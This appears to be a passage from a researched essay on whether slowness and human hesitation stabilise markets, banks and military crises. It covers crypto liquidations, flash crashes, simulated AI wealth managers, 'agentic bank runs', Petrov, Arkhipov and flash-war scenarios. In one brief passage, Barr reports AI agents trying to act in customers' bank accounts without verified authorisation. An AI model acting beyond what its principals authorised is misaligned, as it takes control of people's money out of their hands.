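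On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth within hours, and many smaller coins fell much further. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures of positions in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. It warned that the true total was probably higher, because at least one large exchange does not publish every closure. Some exchanges ran short of money to cover losing accounts, so they closed some winning positions.

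This is probably the purest case in finance of agents following their instructions faithfully and without human friction, since no broker could give a good customer until the morning to pay. But the traders had also borrowed heavily, and with less borrowing the same software would have had little to sell. A lender who waits may lose money if the market keeps falling, so exchanges that allow high levels of borrowing close positions quickly to protect themselves and their other customers. The exchange could rely on its software to do this without delay, which probably helped make such heavy borrowing possible and so led customers to take larger risks.

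### Fast traders in ordinary moves and in the worst ones

Individual crashes are poor evidence of how fast traders behave the rest of the time. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, studied the largest sudden price moves in shares on Nasdaq. On average, high-frequency traders went against the move, buying when slower traders were selling heavily, and the study found little sign that they had caused it. But when several shares made extreme moves at the same time, high-frequency traders took more liquidity from the market than they supplied.

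*High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), a study of French shares, was more critical. High-frequency traders, including those the exchange paid to keep trading orderly, made the falls worse during flash crashes, while slower traders bought at the reduced prices. This gives some support to the idea that people who take their time can steady a market, although these traders did so by buying when others would not, rather than by holding back.

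The two studies agree more than they first appear to. A fast trader with limited capacity can absorb a disturbance in one share while the rest of the market is calm, as the middlemen did for the first few minutes of the 2010 crash. When the whole market falls, all the fast traders reach their limits at about the same time. Automation may therefore reduce the number of small disturbances but make the rare large ones worse, and a regulator looking at the average day would see only the improvement. Kirilenko and colleagues suggested that such events might be part of a "new normal", citing a sudden disturbance in the US government bond market in October 2014.

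### AI wealth managers

The programs in these crashes followed fairly simple rules. AI agents that read the news, form opinions and trade for ordinary savers could bring the same problem to many more people. Kohli, an independent researcher, has built a simulated market to find out what might happen. It contains shares in twenty large American companies, and their underlying returns come from reshuffled stretches of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022. Each client has an agent that works through four steps:

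1. It forms a view of how each share will do. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is peculiar to the company that supplies the model, and part reflects the client's own situation.
2. If the client talks to it that day, it updates the client's mix of shares. Clients talk to their agents more often after large market moves.
3. It runs an automatic risk check. Half of the agents reduce their shareholdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten cut them by half when the client's savings have fallen 15% from their peak.
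4. It trades immediately, and the combined trades of all the agents move prices.

Kohli based the model's figures on measurements where he could. One provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and an earlier study suggested that about half of the variation in a model's views is shared with other models. With these figures, the views of any number of agents are only about as varied as those of two independent investors. Dividing the clients evenly among a very large number of providers would raise that number to only 3.5, because the models' views would still overlap.

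His main measure is the fall in the market that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This fall is about 0.6% if agents manage 1% of the market, 1.4% if they manage 5%, and 2.2% if they manage 15%. Ordinary measures of volatility hardly change, so a regulator who watched only those would miss the problem.

Kohli also compared these agents with an older kind of automated adviser that had identical views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days. The fast agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. This comparison does not isolate the effect of slowness, because the older adviser also reviewed different clients on different days, ignored small changes and did not react to clients' sudden interest after a market move. Some of its advantage must come from staggering the reviews, which made clients' trades less similar at any one time. The ratio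 is also imprecise, at 1.82 ± 0.79 when agents manage 5% of the market.

He then tested changes that might make the market safer, with agents managing 5% of it. The table shows how each change affected the worst falls.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | +0.2% (no clear effect) |
| Large random variation added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
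| Trades spread over ten days | −36% |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% |
| A limit on the agents' trading on heavy days | −27% to −59%, depending on strictness |
| Five-day trades, different settings and a moderate limit together | −63% |

More varied opinions did not help, because opinions mostly move money between shares. An agent that comes to prefer airlines to banks sells one and buys the other, which leaves the overall market about the same. The whole market falls when risk checks lead everybody to hold fewer shares of every kind. Different settings for different clients break up that common reaction, and slower trading gives the market time to absorb it. The combined changes had no measurable cost to clients and reduced the worst falls by 59–70% under fourteen alternative sets of assumptions.

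The model also gives reason to doubt that a panic grows from round to round. Kohli calculates how much an initial fall grows as agents react to it. A feedback strength of 0.5 doubles the fall, and 0.95 makes it twenty times as large. One version of the simulation should have made chain reactions more likely, because every agent used the risk rules and prices moved in proportion to trades. Even there, the estimated feedback strength was only 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6%. Most of the damage came from agents responding together to the same bad news, so delay helped mainly by spreading out the first wave of selling.

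The best remedy depended on the rule the agents followed. When they all reacted to volatility, different settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while five-day trading reduced them by only 19%. When they all reacted to losses, five-day trading reduced the worst falls by 34%, and different settings made no clear difference. A general requirement to slow down would therefore leave much of the problem in place when agents react to volatility.

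Variety among providers does limit the damage if one of them makes a mistake. When Kohli made the dominant provider's model too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by about 1%. The same error at one of ten equal providers caused a fall of 0.2%. Variety gave no protection when every model received the same false signal.

Kohli also replayed past crises with his agents in the market. If they had managed 10% of the market, the fall of early 2020 would have been nearly nine percentage points deeper. The long decline of 2008 would have ended slightly shallower, because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom. Like the traders of 2010, the fast agents did the most harm when prices fell quickly.

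These results come from a single-author preprint. Its agents are not language models; they follow fixed rules and cannot doubt a signal or notice that everybody else is selling. The model also leaves out professional investors, who might anticipate the agents' selling and buy cheaply, or sell ahead of it as traders did in 1987. It is most useful for showing that risk rules can make a market fragile even when opinions vary.

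*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar mix of calm and uniformity among language models trading in laboratory markets of a kind in which people reliably produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices close to what the asset was worth, and most forecast prices better than people do. But their results were more alike than those of human traders, which suggests their strategies varied less. They may start fewer panics but behave more alike if one begins. In Danielsson's (2024) theoretical model, however, AI makes financial crises faster and more severe. The likelihood of a crisis depends on how well the authorities use AI themselves, and he and his co-author propose that the authorities set up automatic emergency lending.

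### What firms and central banks are doing now

Banks and trading firms have not yet given AI agents much of this power. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found that firms had not deployed AI agents in ways that threatened the financial system as a whole, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). The claim that delegating to AI agents removes human friction from markets is therefore still mostly a forecast, although older kinds of automation had already removed much of that friction.

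In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. She suggested other protections, including market-wide switches to stop faulty AI from trading and agents whose goals take the public interest into account. The second would in effect build a kind of discretion into the software. Such an agent might sell less than its owner would like during a panic, and an owner who found out might well choose a different agent.

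The Bank of England is also working with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, on simulations of how AI agents behave. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) puts language models in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out what makes their decisions alike, whether stress makes them more alike, and what might reduce the similarity. The project would test how agents respond when they can interpret the news for themselves, which Kohli's model had to assume. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026.

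## Slowness in banking: depositors who leave their money where it is

Most bank customers hardly react to interest rates. In September 2026 the average American checking account paid 0.1% interest a year, while some online accounts paid between 3.3% and 5.0%. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made this comparison in *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, using the checking account average from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits. The average savings account paid 0.4%. According to BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten*, a balance of $10,000 earns $10 a year in the checking account and roughly $300 to $500 in an online one.

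Most people who leave their money in the worse account haven't got round to moving it, and few have doubts about the better one. In Pizzolato's *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?*, the consultant Daniela Hawkins says her bank never had to worry about her savings because she was "too busy working to think about it". This inertia is an extreme form of slowness, because the better account has been in plain sight for years and the customer still hasn't switched.

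### What inertia is worth to a bank

A hypothetical bank shows why this matters for stability. It has 100 in deposits and has lent all of it for ten years at a fixed 3%. The deposits cost it 2 a year, mostly for branches and staff because it pays almost no interest. That leaves a profit of 1 a year.

Now suppose market interest rates rise to 5%. Because the loans bring in only 3 a year, their market price falls to about 85. If every depositor asked for their money, the bank would be 15 short. But if the depositors stay, the bank goes on collecting 3 and spending 2 each year, and the borrowers repay the full 100 at the end. The deposits cost the bank 2 a year, while the same money would cost 5 in the market. That saving is worth about 23 over the ten years, which more than covers the loss of 15.

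With these numbers, the bank can lose a third of its depositors and stay solvent. The saving on the remaining two-thirds is worth about 15, which only just covers the loss on the loans, assuming that the cost of branches and staff shrinks in step with deposits. If any more leave, the bank owes more than its assets are worth, even though every borrower has paid on time. It cannot easily pay people to stay, because one extra percentage point of interest for every depositor would use up its whole profit.

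The economists Drechsler, Savov, Schnabl and Wang call the resulting danger a deposit franchise run. The deposit franchise is the value a bank gets from customers who accept low interest on their deposits. It grows when market rates rise, which is also when long-term loans lose value, so it works as a kind of insurance for the bank. But it disappears if the customers leave. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a run succeeds because a bank can't sell its loans quickly at a good price. A deposit franchise run could bring down even a bank that was able to sell every loan quickly at the full market price.

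Higher rates also give depositors more reason to leave. A customer with $10,000 in a checking account gives up almost nothing when market rates are near zero, but gives up $490 a year when they are at 5%, which is also when the bank most needs the customer to stay.

### When moving money became easy

Savers have escaped low rates before without AI. In the 1970s, an American rule called Regulation Q capped the interest that banks could pay. Money market funds, which invest customers' cash in short-term debt and pass on most of the return, were not subject to the cap. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), their assets grew from virtually nothing to about $220 billion by the end of 1982, or roughly 15% of bank deposits. Banks lobbied for tighter rules on the funds and for relief from the cap. More than forty years ago, they also invented "sweep" arrangements, very simple automated agents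 that moved spare money overnight from checking accounts into investments that paid more.

The savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, had a harder time. They had lent at fixed rates for as long as thirty years and now had to pay more to keep their deposits, much like the invented bank. More than a thousand of them failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Reckless lending and fraud caused many of those failures, so the figure overstates the effect of savers moving their money. Most of the damage built up over years, and few of the failures began with a panic.

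In a more recent case, the Chinese payment company Alipay began in 2013 to offer its users a money market fund called Yu'e Bao. Savers had known for years that better returns existed, as *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium* points out, but they moved their money only when it took a single tap in an app they already had. At least a third of the population came to use the fund, and banks' profit margins came under pressure. Yu'e Bao deposited much of its users' money with banks at higher rates than the users could have got themselves, so the banks kept most of the money but paid more interest on it.

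Koont, Santos and Zingales looked for the same effect among American banks. They found that when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, deposits left banks with good digital services faster than they left other banks, and the digital banks had to raise their deposit rates by more. They call this gradual departure a "bank walk". Customers who choose a digital bank may already pay more attention to interest rates, so an app may not make an inattentive saver more attentive.

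These cases support the claim that friction keeps deposits in place, since money moved whenever moving it became easier. They give less support to the claim that friction has prevented sudden collapses. Where savers moved their money gradually, banks usually lost profits first and had time to adjust.

### How fast runs have been

Sudden runs are a different matter, and they have sometimes been very fast. The table compares three large American ones, using approximate figures.

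| Bank | Date | Deposits withdrawn | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 30% in ten days | 3% |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 9% ($16.7 billion) in ten days | 0.9% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 25% ($42 billion) in one day | 25% |

Smartphones may be only part of the explanation for the last row. In *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (Rose, 2023), a St. Louis Fed essay, Federal Reserve historian Jonathan Rose lists three explanations that regulators gave for the runs of 2022 and 2023: technology let customers withdraw faster, social media spread the news and helped depositors coordinate, and a few banks relied heavily on uninsured deposits from customers with connections to one another.

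Rose doubts that new technology explains as much as people assume. Major corporations made most of the withdrawals in the earlier runs on the largest banks, and they had been able to withdraw money electronically since the late 1970s. New technology could therefore have made a large difference only for households and small businesses. The table gives him some support, because Washington Mutual lost deposits more slowly in 2008 than Continental Illinois did a generation earlier, even though many people could bank online by then. Washington Mutual's customers were mostly households, and many were fully insured.

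If large depositors could already move money quickly in 1984, much of the difference in 2023 must be how many of them decided to move it at once. About 94% of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were uninsured. Many belonged to young technology companies that shared the same investors. A few of those investors told the companies to withdraw, and many did so within hours. The run owed a great deal to similarity among depositors as well as to speed, and both came from people.

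The bank also had a real weakness. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and by the end of 2022 their losses were nearly as large as the bank's entire capital. Its public accounts showed this months before the run. The bank stayed open during those months because depositors left their money where it was, but managers did not use the time to fix the problem and supervisors did not make them.

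Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 before emergency lending or a deposit guarantee could help it. On the evening of Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday. Staff tried overnight to move assets to the Federal Reserve so that the bank could borrow against them, but they could not arrange enough borrowing in time. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning and announced on Sunday that all its depositors would get their money back. In 1984, by contrast, regulators had ten days to arrange emergency loans and a guarantee for Continental Illinois, which stayed open.

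Depositors who did nothing that Thursday lost access to their money over a weekend but lost none of it. They could not have known this in advance, and a careful adviser would have told each of them to withdraw. A Bloomberg editorial, *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026), warned that future panics could be even faster and noted that AI tools might soon move money automatically.

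### An "agentic bank run"

The IMF paper *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) describes tools that would move deposits instantly according to criteria the customer sets, such as interest, the apparent safety of the bank or the spread of money among several banks. Identity checks might not prevent this, because a customer could give the tool the necessary documents and let it open accounts. The paper says bank runs could become much more frequent.

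In a note published on 27 September 2026, Slok suggested that Meta's assistant Muse and others like it could soon move household cash automatically into accounts that pay more interest. If every household used such an agent, banks could lose much of the cheap money they rely on to make loans, which he considered a problem for the whole financial system.

Agents would move the money under a standing instruction to find the best rate, without the loss of confidence that drives an ordinary bank run. Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to panic but does nothing to stop transfers of this kind. It may even make them easier, because an insured saver can send money to an unfamiliar bank without worrying whether it is sound.

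Beliūnas (2026) points out in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money* that most of the cash would also stay somewhere in the banking system. He expects agents to threaten banks' profits long before they threaten their deposits. That is probably right for the system as a whole, but it doesn't help the bank the money leaves. In the example above, the bank is in trouble once a third of its depositors have gone, whatever their reasons. Any uninsured customers would then have good reason to withdraw too. A search for better interest could turn into an ordinary panic without any change in the agents' instructions.

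Shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo each fell by more than 3% in a single day as Muse climbed the app rankings, Beliūnas reports, and a Goldman Sachs basket of companies that profit from consumers' inertia lost more than 7% in six trading days. These falls reflected investors' expectations, since agents had not yet moved any significant amount of money. According to *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息* in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, the data company Plaid had connected Muse to more than 12,000 American financial institutions and apps. Its announcement said that users could see their balances, transactions, investments and mortgages through the assistant, but did not mention moving money between accounts.

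Experts disagreed mainly about timing. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reported that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia stood in the way for now. People who have not opened a better account in ten years may not get round to authorising an agent either. However, they have to authorise it only once, whereas someone who looks for the best rate by hand has to search again every time rates change. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thought Slok was only slightly premature.

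### Barr's warning

On 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised the possibility of a faster and more dangerous kind of bank run in a speech in Milan, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Barr had led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

Until now, he said, a customer had to order each transfer. An agent could notice a difference in interest rates or a sign of trouble at a bank and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, their withdrawals could speed up runs that "develop in minutes", according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). Banks and regulators might then have no time to respond. According to the Reuters account published by CNA, the danger comes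 even from legitimate agents working for retail customers, so it could arise when the agents are doing their jobs properly.

Barr also said that large banks had already found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts and could not verify that the customers had authorised them. He named no banks and gave no number of incidents. He called for strict authentication, technical limits on what an agent can do, and explicit proof of consent for each specific action. Requiring consent for each action would restore some friction, because an agent would have to wait for approval if the customer was asleep or at work.

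Nobody has reported a bank run caused by AI agents. Barr described one as a future risk, speaking for himself rather than for the Federal Reserve. He also said that, as far as he knew, generative AI was not yet trading autonomously on a large scale. A run that lasted minutes would need a great many customers to authorise agents with similar instructions, and payment systems able to carry the orders that quickly. A bank can process only so many withdrawals an hour, a limit that *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* includes in its simulated banks. Because this limit comes from the bank's own systems, it would remain until the bank upgraded them, even if every depositor had an agent.

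The accuracy of the information matters as much as the speed of the response. In 1814 a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with the false news that Napoleon was dead, and prices on the London market rose before the hoax was exposed. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the episode to argue that a convincing fake video of a failing bank could now have the same effect worldwide within seconds, and that a run would begin before anyone could check the story. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* similarly contrasts a person, who may pause, call the bank or wait for confirmation, with an automated tool that acts on an alert at once.

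This is a stronger argument for human friction than the one from interest rates, because it concerns hesitation. A depositor who rings the bank before withdrawing may learn that the rumour is false, and the call takes minutes. But a developer could also program an agent to check a rumour's source or whether the owner's deposit is insured, and the agent would do so faster and more persistently than most people.

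Agents could also make runs less likely by acting earlier. One of the criteria in the IMF paper was diversification. An agent that divided a company's cash among several banks, keeping each deposit below the insurance limit, would leave the company with no reason to run from any of them. If Silicon Valley Bank's customers had used such agents in 2022, the bank would have had far fewer uninsured deposits to lose in 2023. It might also have lost some deposits sooner, when it still had time to adjust.

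### Two kinds of AI investor

Whether agents would all withdraw at once depends partly on how they make decisions. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank, tested two kinds of AI on a problem closely related to a bank run. Investors had to decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund, which pools savings to buy assets. As in a bank run, those who leave early can force the fund to sell assets at poor prices, and those who stay bear much of the cost.

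The first kind of investor used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Algorithmic traders commonly use methods of this type, according to *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work. The second kind was a large language model, which reads a description of the situation and reasons about it.

The Q-learning investors coordinated well, tending to do the same thing. But when the assets might default, they withdrew their money too often, which made the fund more fragile. The language models seemed to grasp the structure of the problem and were less prone to runs, but they formed different beliefs, which made it harder for them to coordinate and for anyone to predict what they would do.

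Trial and error can make a program withdraw too readily. Suppose that withdrawing always pays 1, while waiting pays 1.5 four times out of five and nothing the fifth time. Waiting is the better choice, with an average of 1.2. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action and moves it part of the way towards each new result. If it has correctly scored waiting at 1.2 and moves the score halfway each time, one bad result cuts the score to 0.6. The program then switches to withdrawing, and unless it occasionally experiments, it never gets the good results that would correct the score. Investors in the same fund get the same bad results, so many programs could stop waiting together. A similar process may explain part of the excessive withdrawals in *Ex Machina*, though interactions among the investors could have the same effect.

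After one bad outcome, a program of this sort keeps avoiding whatever led to it. Hesitation would help only if it came before a withdrawal, but the program's training has taught it to withdraw without hesitating.

The finding that language models run less often than Q-learning programs seems to conflict with the simulations described earlier. Language models brought down most of the banks in the games by Fu and colleagues, and most uninsured depositors withdrew in the simulations by Ruaño and Rajan. But a language model can run less often than a Q-learning program and still run often. The experiments also differ, which could explain the gap. Anand and colleagues studied a fund rather than a bank, and Ruaño and Rajan linked their depositors through a network modelled on Twitter activity in March 2023, during the run on Silicon Valley Bank. An artificial depositor that constantly hears about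 other people's withdrawals has more reason to withdraw too.

Regulators would need different precautions for the two kinds of AI. Learning programs that move together could drain a fund quickly, but a regulator could discover this tendency by testing them. Disagreement among language models might prevent some runs, but it would also make a calm laboratory result a poor guide to the next crisis. Agents from the same provider might disagree less than the investors in the experiment did, especially if the provider gave them all the same standing instructions about which banks to avoid.

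### Who pays for inertia

One objection to treating inertia as a safeguard is that savers pay for it. In the invented bank, the 23 that covered the fall in the value of the loans came from depositors who accepted far less than the market rate. An agent that moves their money to a better account helps them, and a rule that prevented this for the sake of stability would protect banks at their customers' expense. The cost falls mostly on people who are too busy to shop around or don't know that better accounts exist, while companies with millions to deposit can negotiate better rates.

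Savers who accept low interest get branches and payment services for less than they cost the bank to provide. Their cheap deposits also help fund long fixed-rate loans, some of which would probably cost more or run for shorter periods if depositors demanded market rates. Bank failures also hurt people who never had an account at the bank. The FDIC first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, and it recovers such losses from other banks. Still, households never agreed to pay $490 a year on a $10,000 balance, and these benefits don't show that the price is fair.

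The objection is therefore a good argument against relying permanently on depositors' inertia. A bank that expected its customers to leave for a better rate could pay them more, lend for shorter periods or hold more capital, and would then depend less on their inattention. Competition from money market funds pushed American banks partway toward this, and customers benefited.

Losing depositors quickly is difficult for a bank because of the loans it has already made. If depositors leave over ten years, the bank can let its old loans fall due and make new ones at the new rates. If a popular assistant moved the same depositors in one year, the bank would still hold most of its old loans at the old rates.

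## Hesitation in military crises

A government that expects an attack may have reason to strike first, just as a depositor who expects a bank run has reason to withdraw first. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, explained the problem with a burglary. A householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Even if the burglar only wants to leave and the householder would happily let him go, either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

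Crisis instability is strategists' term for a situation in which each side has reason to attack because it fears the other will. Schelling asked whether it could trap two rational governments that both understood their predicament. He examined how a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" as each side took account of the other's fear.

Suppose each of two states has a 2% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each adds half of the chance it sees of its rival attacking. Both chances rise to 3%, then 3.5%, and settle at 4%. If each state instead adds nine-tenths of its rival's chance, they settle at 20%. If each adds more than its rival's full chance, they rise until an attack is certain. The numbers are made up, but the fraction each state adds plays the same role as feedback strength in a market.

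In a crisis, the strength of the feedback depends largely on what a state loses by waiting. Suppose a state loses 40 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. It does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40%. States lose less by waiting when their forces can survive an attack. If both states keep missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, a first strike prevents hardly any of the retaliation, and the state that strikes first might lose 95. It should then wait unless it is more than 95% sure of an attack. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a December 1960 magazine article, Schelling argued for forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed.

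Doubt lowers a government's estimate of the chance that an attack is coming, and time allows somebody to check. But a warning system that requires more evidence before raising an alarm may miss a real attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling points out that a system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and provoke a war. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, guarding against one generally makes the other more likely.

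### A missile warning in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Soviet investigators later traced it to sunlight reflected off high clouds. Relations between the superpowers were very bad that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September and killed all 269 people on board.

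Most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own later interviews, including those with the American journalist David Hoffman. He said a real American attack would have involved hundreds of missiles rather than five. The satellite system was new and he did not trust it, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also said he was never certain, and that much of his decision was a gut feeling. This was hesitation in the strict sense, since he doubted the signal.

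Historians and specialists disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that the Soviet Union would never have considered a launch on the evidence of one warning system. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has described a procedure with several further checks. If they are right, Petrov's superiors would probably have recognized the false alarm a few minutes later, when ground radars still showed nothing. Others doubt that nervous leaders would have waited calmly.

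Petrov believed that his background mattered. He was an engineer who had helped write the centre's instructions, while many of the officers on other shifts, he said, had learned mainly to give and obey orders. If he was right, the safeguard that night was his own experience, which was available only when he was on duty.

### A submarine in 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice charges to force it to the surface. The United States had told Moscow that it would use such charges as a signal, but Soviet submarine commanders later said the notice never reached them. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. B-59's batteries were nearly empty, the heat on board was extreme, and the crew had been out of contact with Moscow. The submarine surfaced without firing.

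The best-known account of events on board comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine. In Orlov's version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped calm him, and the officers decided to surface.

Arkhipov gave a different account in 1997. He placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, fired their guns nearby and blinded the officers with searchlights. Savitsky took this for an attack and ordered the crew to dive and ready a torpedo. But a signalman had got stuck in the hatch with his lamp, which delayed the captain. In those seconds Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling an apology, and the officers dropped the order. On this account, the accidental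 delay helped as well as judgement.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, doubted that Savitsky had seriously meant to fire. There is little evidence for the popular story that three officers held a vote and only Arkhipov refused. Historians can be confident about the nuclear torpedo, the charges and the surfacing, but accounts of the conversations on board depend on what a few men remembered decades later.

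### What the close calls can prove

We know about Petrov and Arkhipov because war did not follow. If an officer had hesitated and nuclear war had followed anyway, few historians might have survived to record it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, applies the same reasoning to the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which may look stronger than it is because we can observe only crises that ended without their use.

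How much danger each man averted is also uncertain. If there was an even chance that Petrov's superiors would have believed a report of an attack, and a one-in-five chance that the leadership would then have launched, his hesitation had a one-in-ten chance of preventing a war. That would still make it one of the most valuable decisions anyone has ever made, but it would not mean that he certainly saved the world.

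Conventional crises are a better test, since some of them ended in war and left many witnesses. In July 1914 humans made the decisions, slowly by modern standards. Britain entered the war 37 days after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo. Leaders also hesitated. On 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II approved the mobilisation of the whole Russian army, withdrew his approval that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, and was persuaded to give it again the next day. On 1 August the German emperor asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead of west. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men.

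Moltke's answer is the main evidence for the view, cited by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, that railway timetables helped to cause the war. On this view, the side that mobilised second risked defeat, so the leaders' doubts came too late to have an effect. Other historians reject it. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders had knowingly risked a general war, and perhaps wanted one. Marc Trachtenberg argued that governments understood what mobilisation meant and chose to accept it. If either is right, more time to decide would not have done much to prevent the war.

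Some historians think that delay made the 1914 crisis worse. Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks to send Serbia its ultimatum. By then much of the sympathy for Austria had faded, and a quick attack on Serbia might have stayed a local war.

The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence for the value of deciding slowly. American officials showed President Kennedy the photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, and he announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. His brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, later wrote that they would have chosen a far riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day. His memoir plays down how hawkish he was at the start, but recordings of the meetings confirm the general shift in opinion. The advisers used the time to debate, whereas the governments of 1914 spent much of July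 on holiday or keeping their plans secret.

### When speed deters

Faster forces can also prevent wars. If a ship's guns can shoot down a missile within seconds of detecting it, an enemy has less to gain from a surprise attack. The defence also reduces the damage from being struck first, so a government can more safely wait for better evidence.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and others have studied a second way in which speed might deter. A threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe if the leader making it would have every reason not to carry it out. Handing the decision to a machine removes the leader's chance to reconsider. Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, set in an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that automated nuclear threats could be more credible than ordinary ones, a result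 Payne describes as troubling for crisis stability. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems extremely dangerous.

A fast defence that fires at a seagull wastes ammunition, but an automatic retaliation system that responds to a false alarm starts the war it was supposed to deter. The retaliation system also deters only if the enemy believes that nobody can stop it.

### The flash war

Scharre's "flash war" could begin between two navies that keep armed drones in the same strait. The first navy's drones answer any hostile act with an equal one, while the second navy's drones answer with a slightly stronger one to discourage further acts. A commander might reasonably approve either rule. When one of the first navy's drones strays too close to one of the second's, the second warns it off with a radar lock, the first returns the lock, the second jams its signals, the first jams back, and the second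 opens fire. The exchange would last a couple of hours if a person took half an hour to approve each step, but software could complete it in less than a minute.

A similar escalation happened in a peaceful setting on Amazon's website in 2011. One bookseller's program set the price of a textbook about flies at 1.27 times a rival's price, while the rival's program set its own price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached more than $23 million before anybody stepped in. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, so the escalation did not require speed, only that nobody who would have found the price absurd was reviewing it.

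A seller can correct a mistaken price, and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the Flash Crash, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Scharre also argues that rival armed forces have strong reasons to hide how their software behaves, so neither can test its system against the other's in advance. The extra hours that human decisions take would help only if people used them, for example if an admiral asked whether the first drone had been lost or a head of state telephoned the other side.

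Nobody has reported a flash war. The closest evidence comes from games, including one that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played the governments in a crisis involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas, all of which had advanced autonomous weapons. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also switched systems to autonomous operation to show resolve, much as Schwartz and Horowitz's findings would predict. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines were likely to be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, particularly attempts to calm things down. This was one exploratory game in which people imagined how the machines would behave, so it shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it would operate.

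### Language models as leaders

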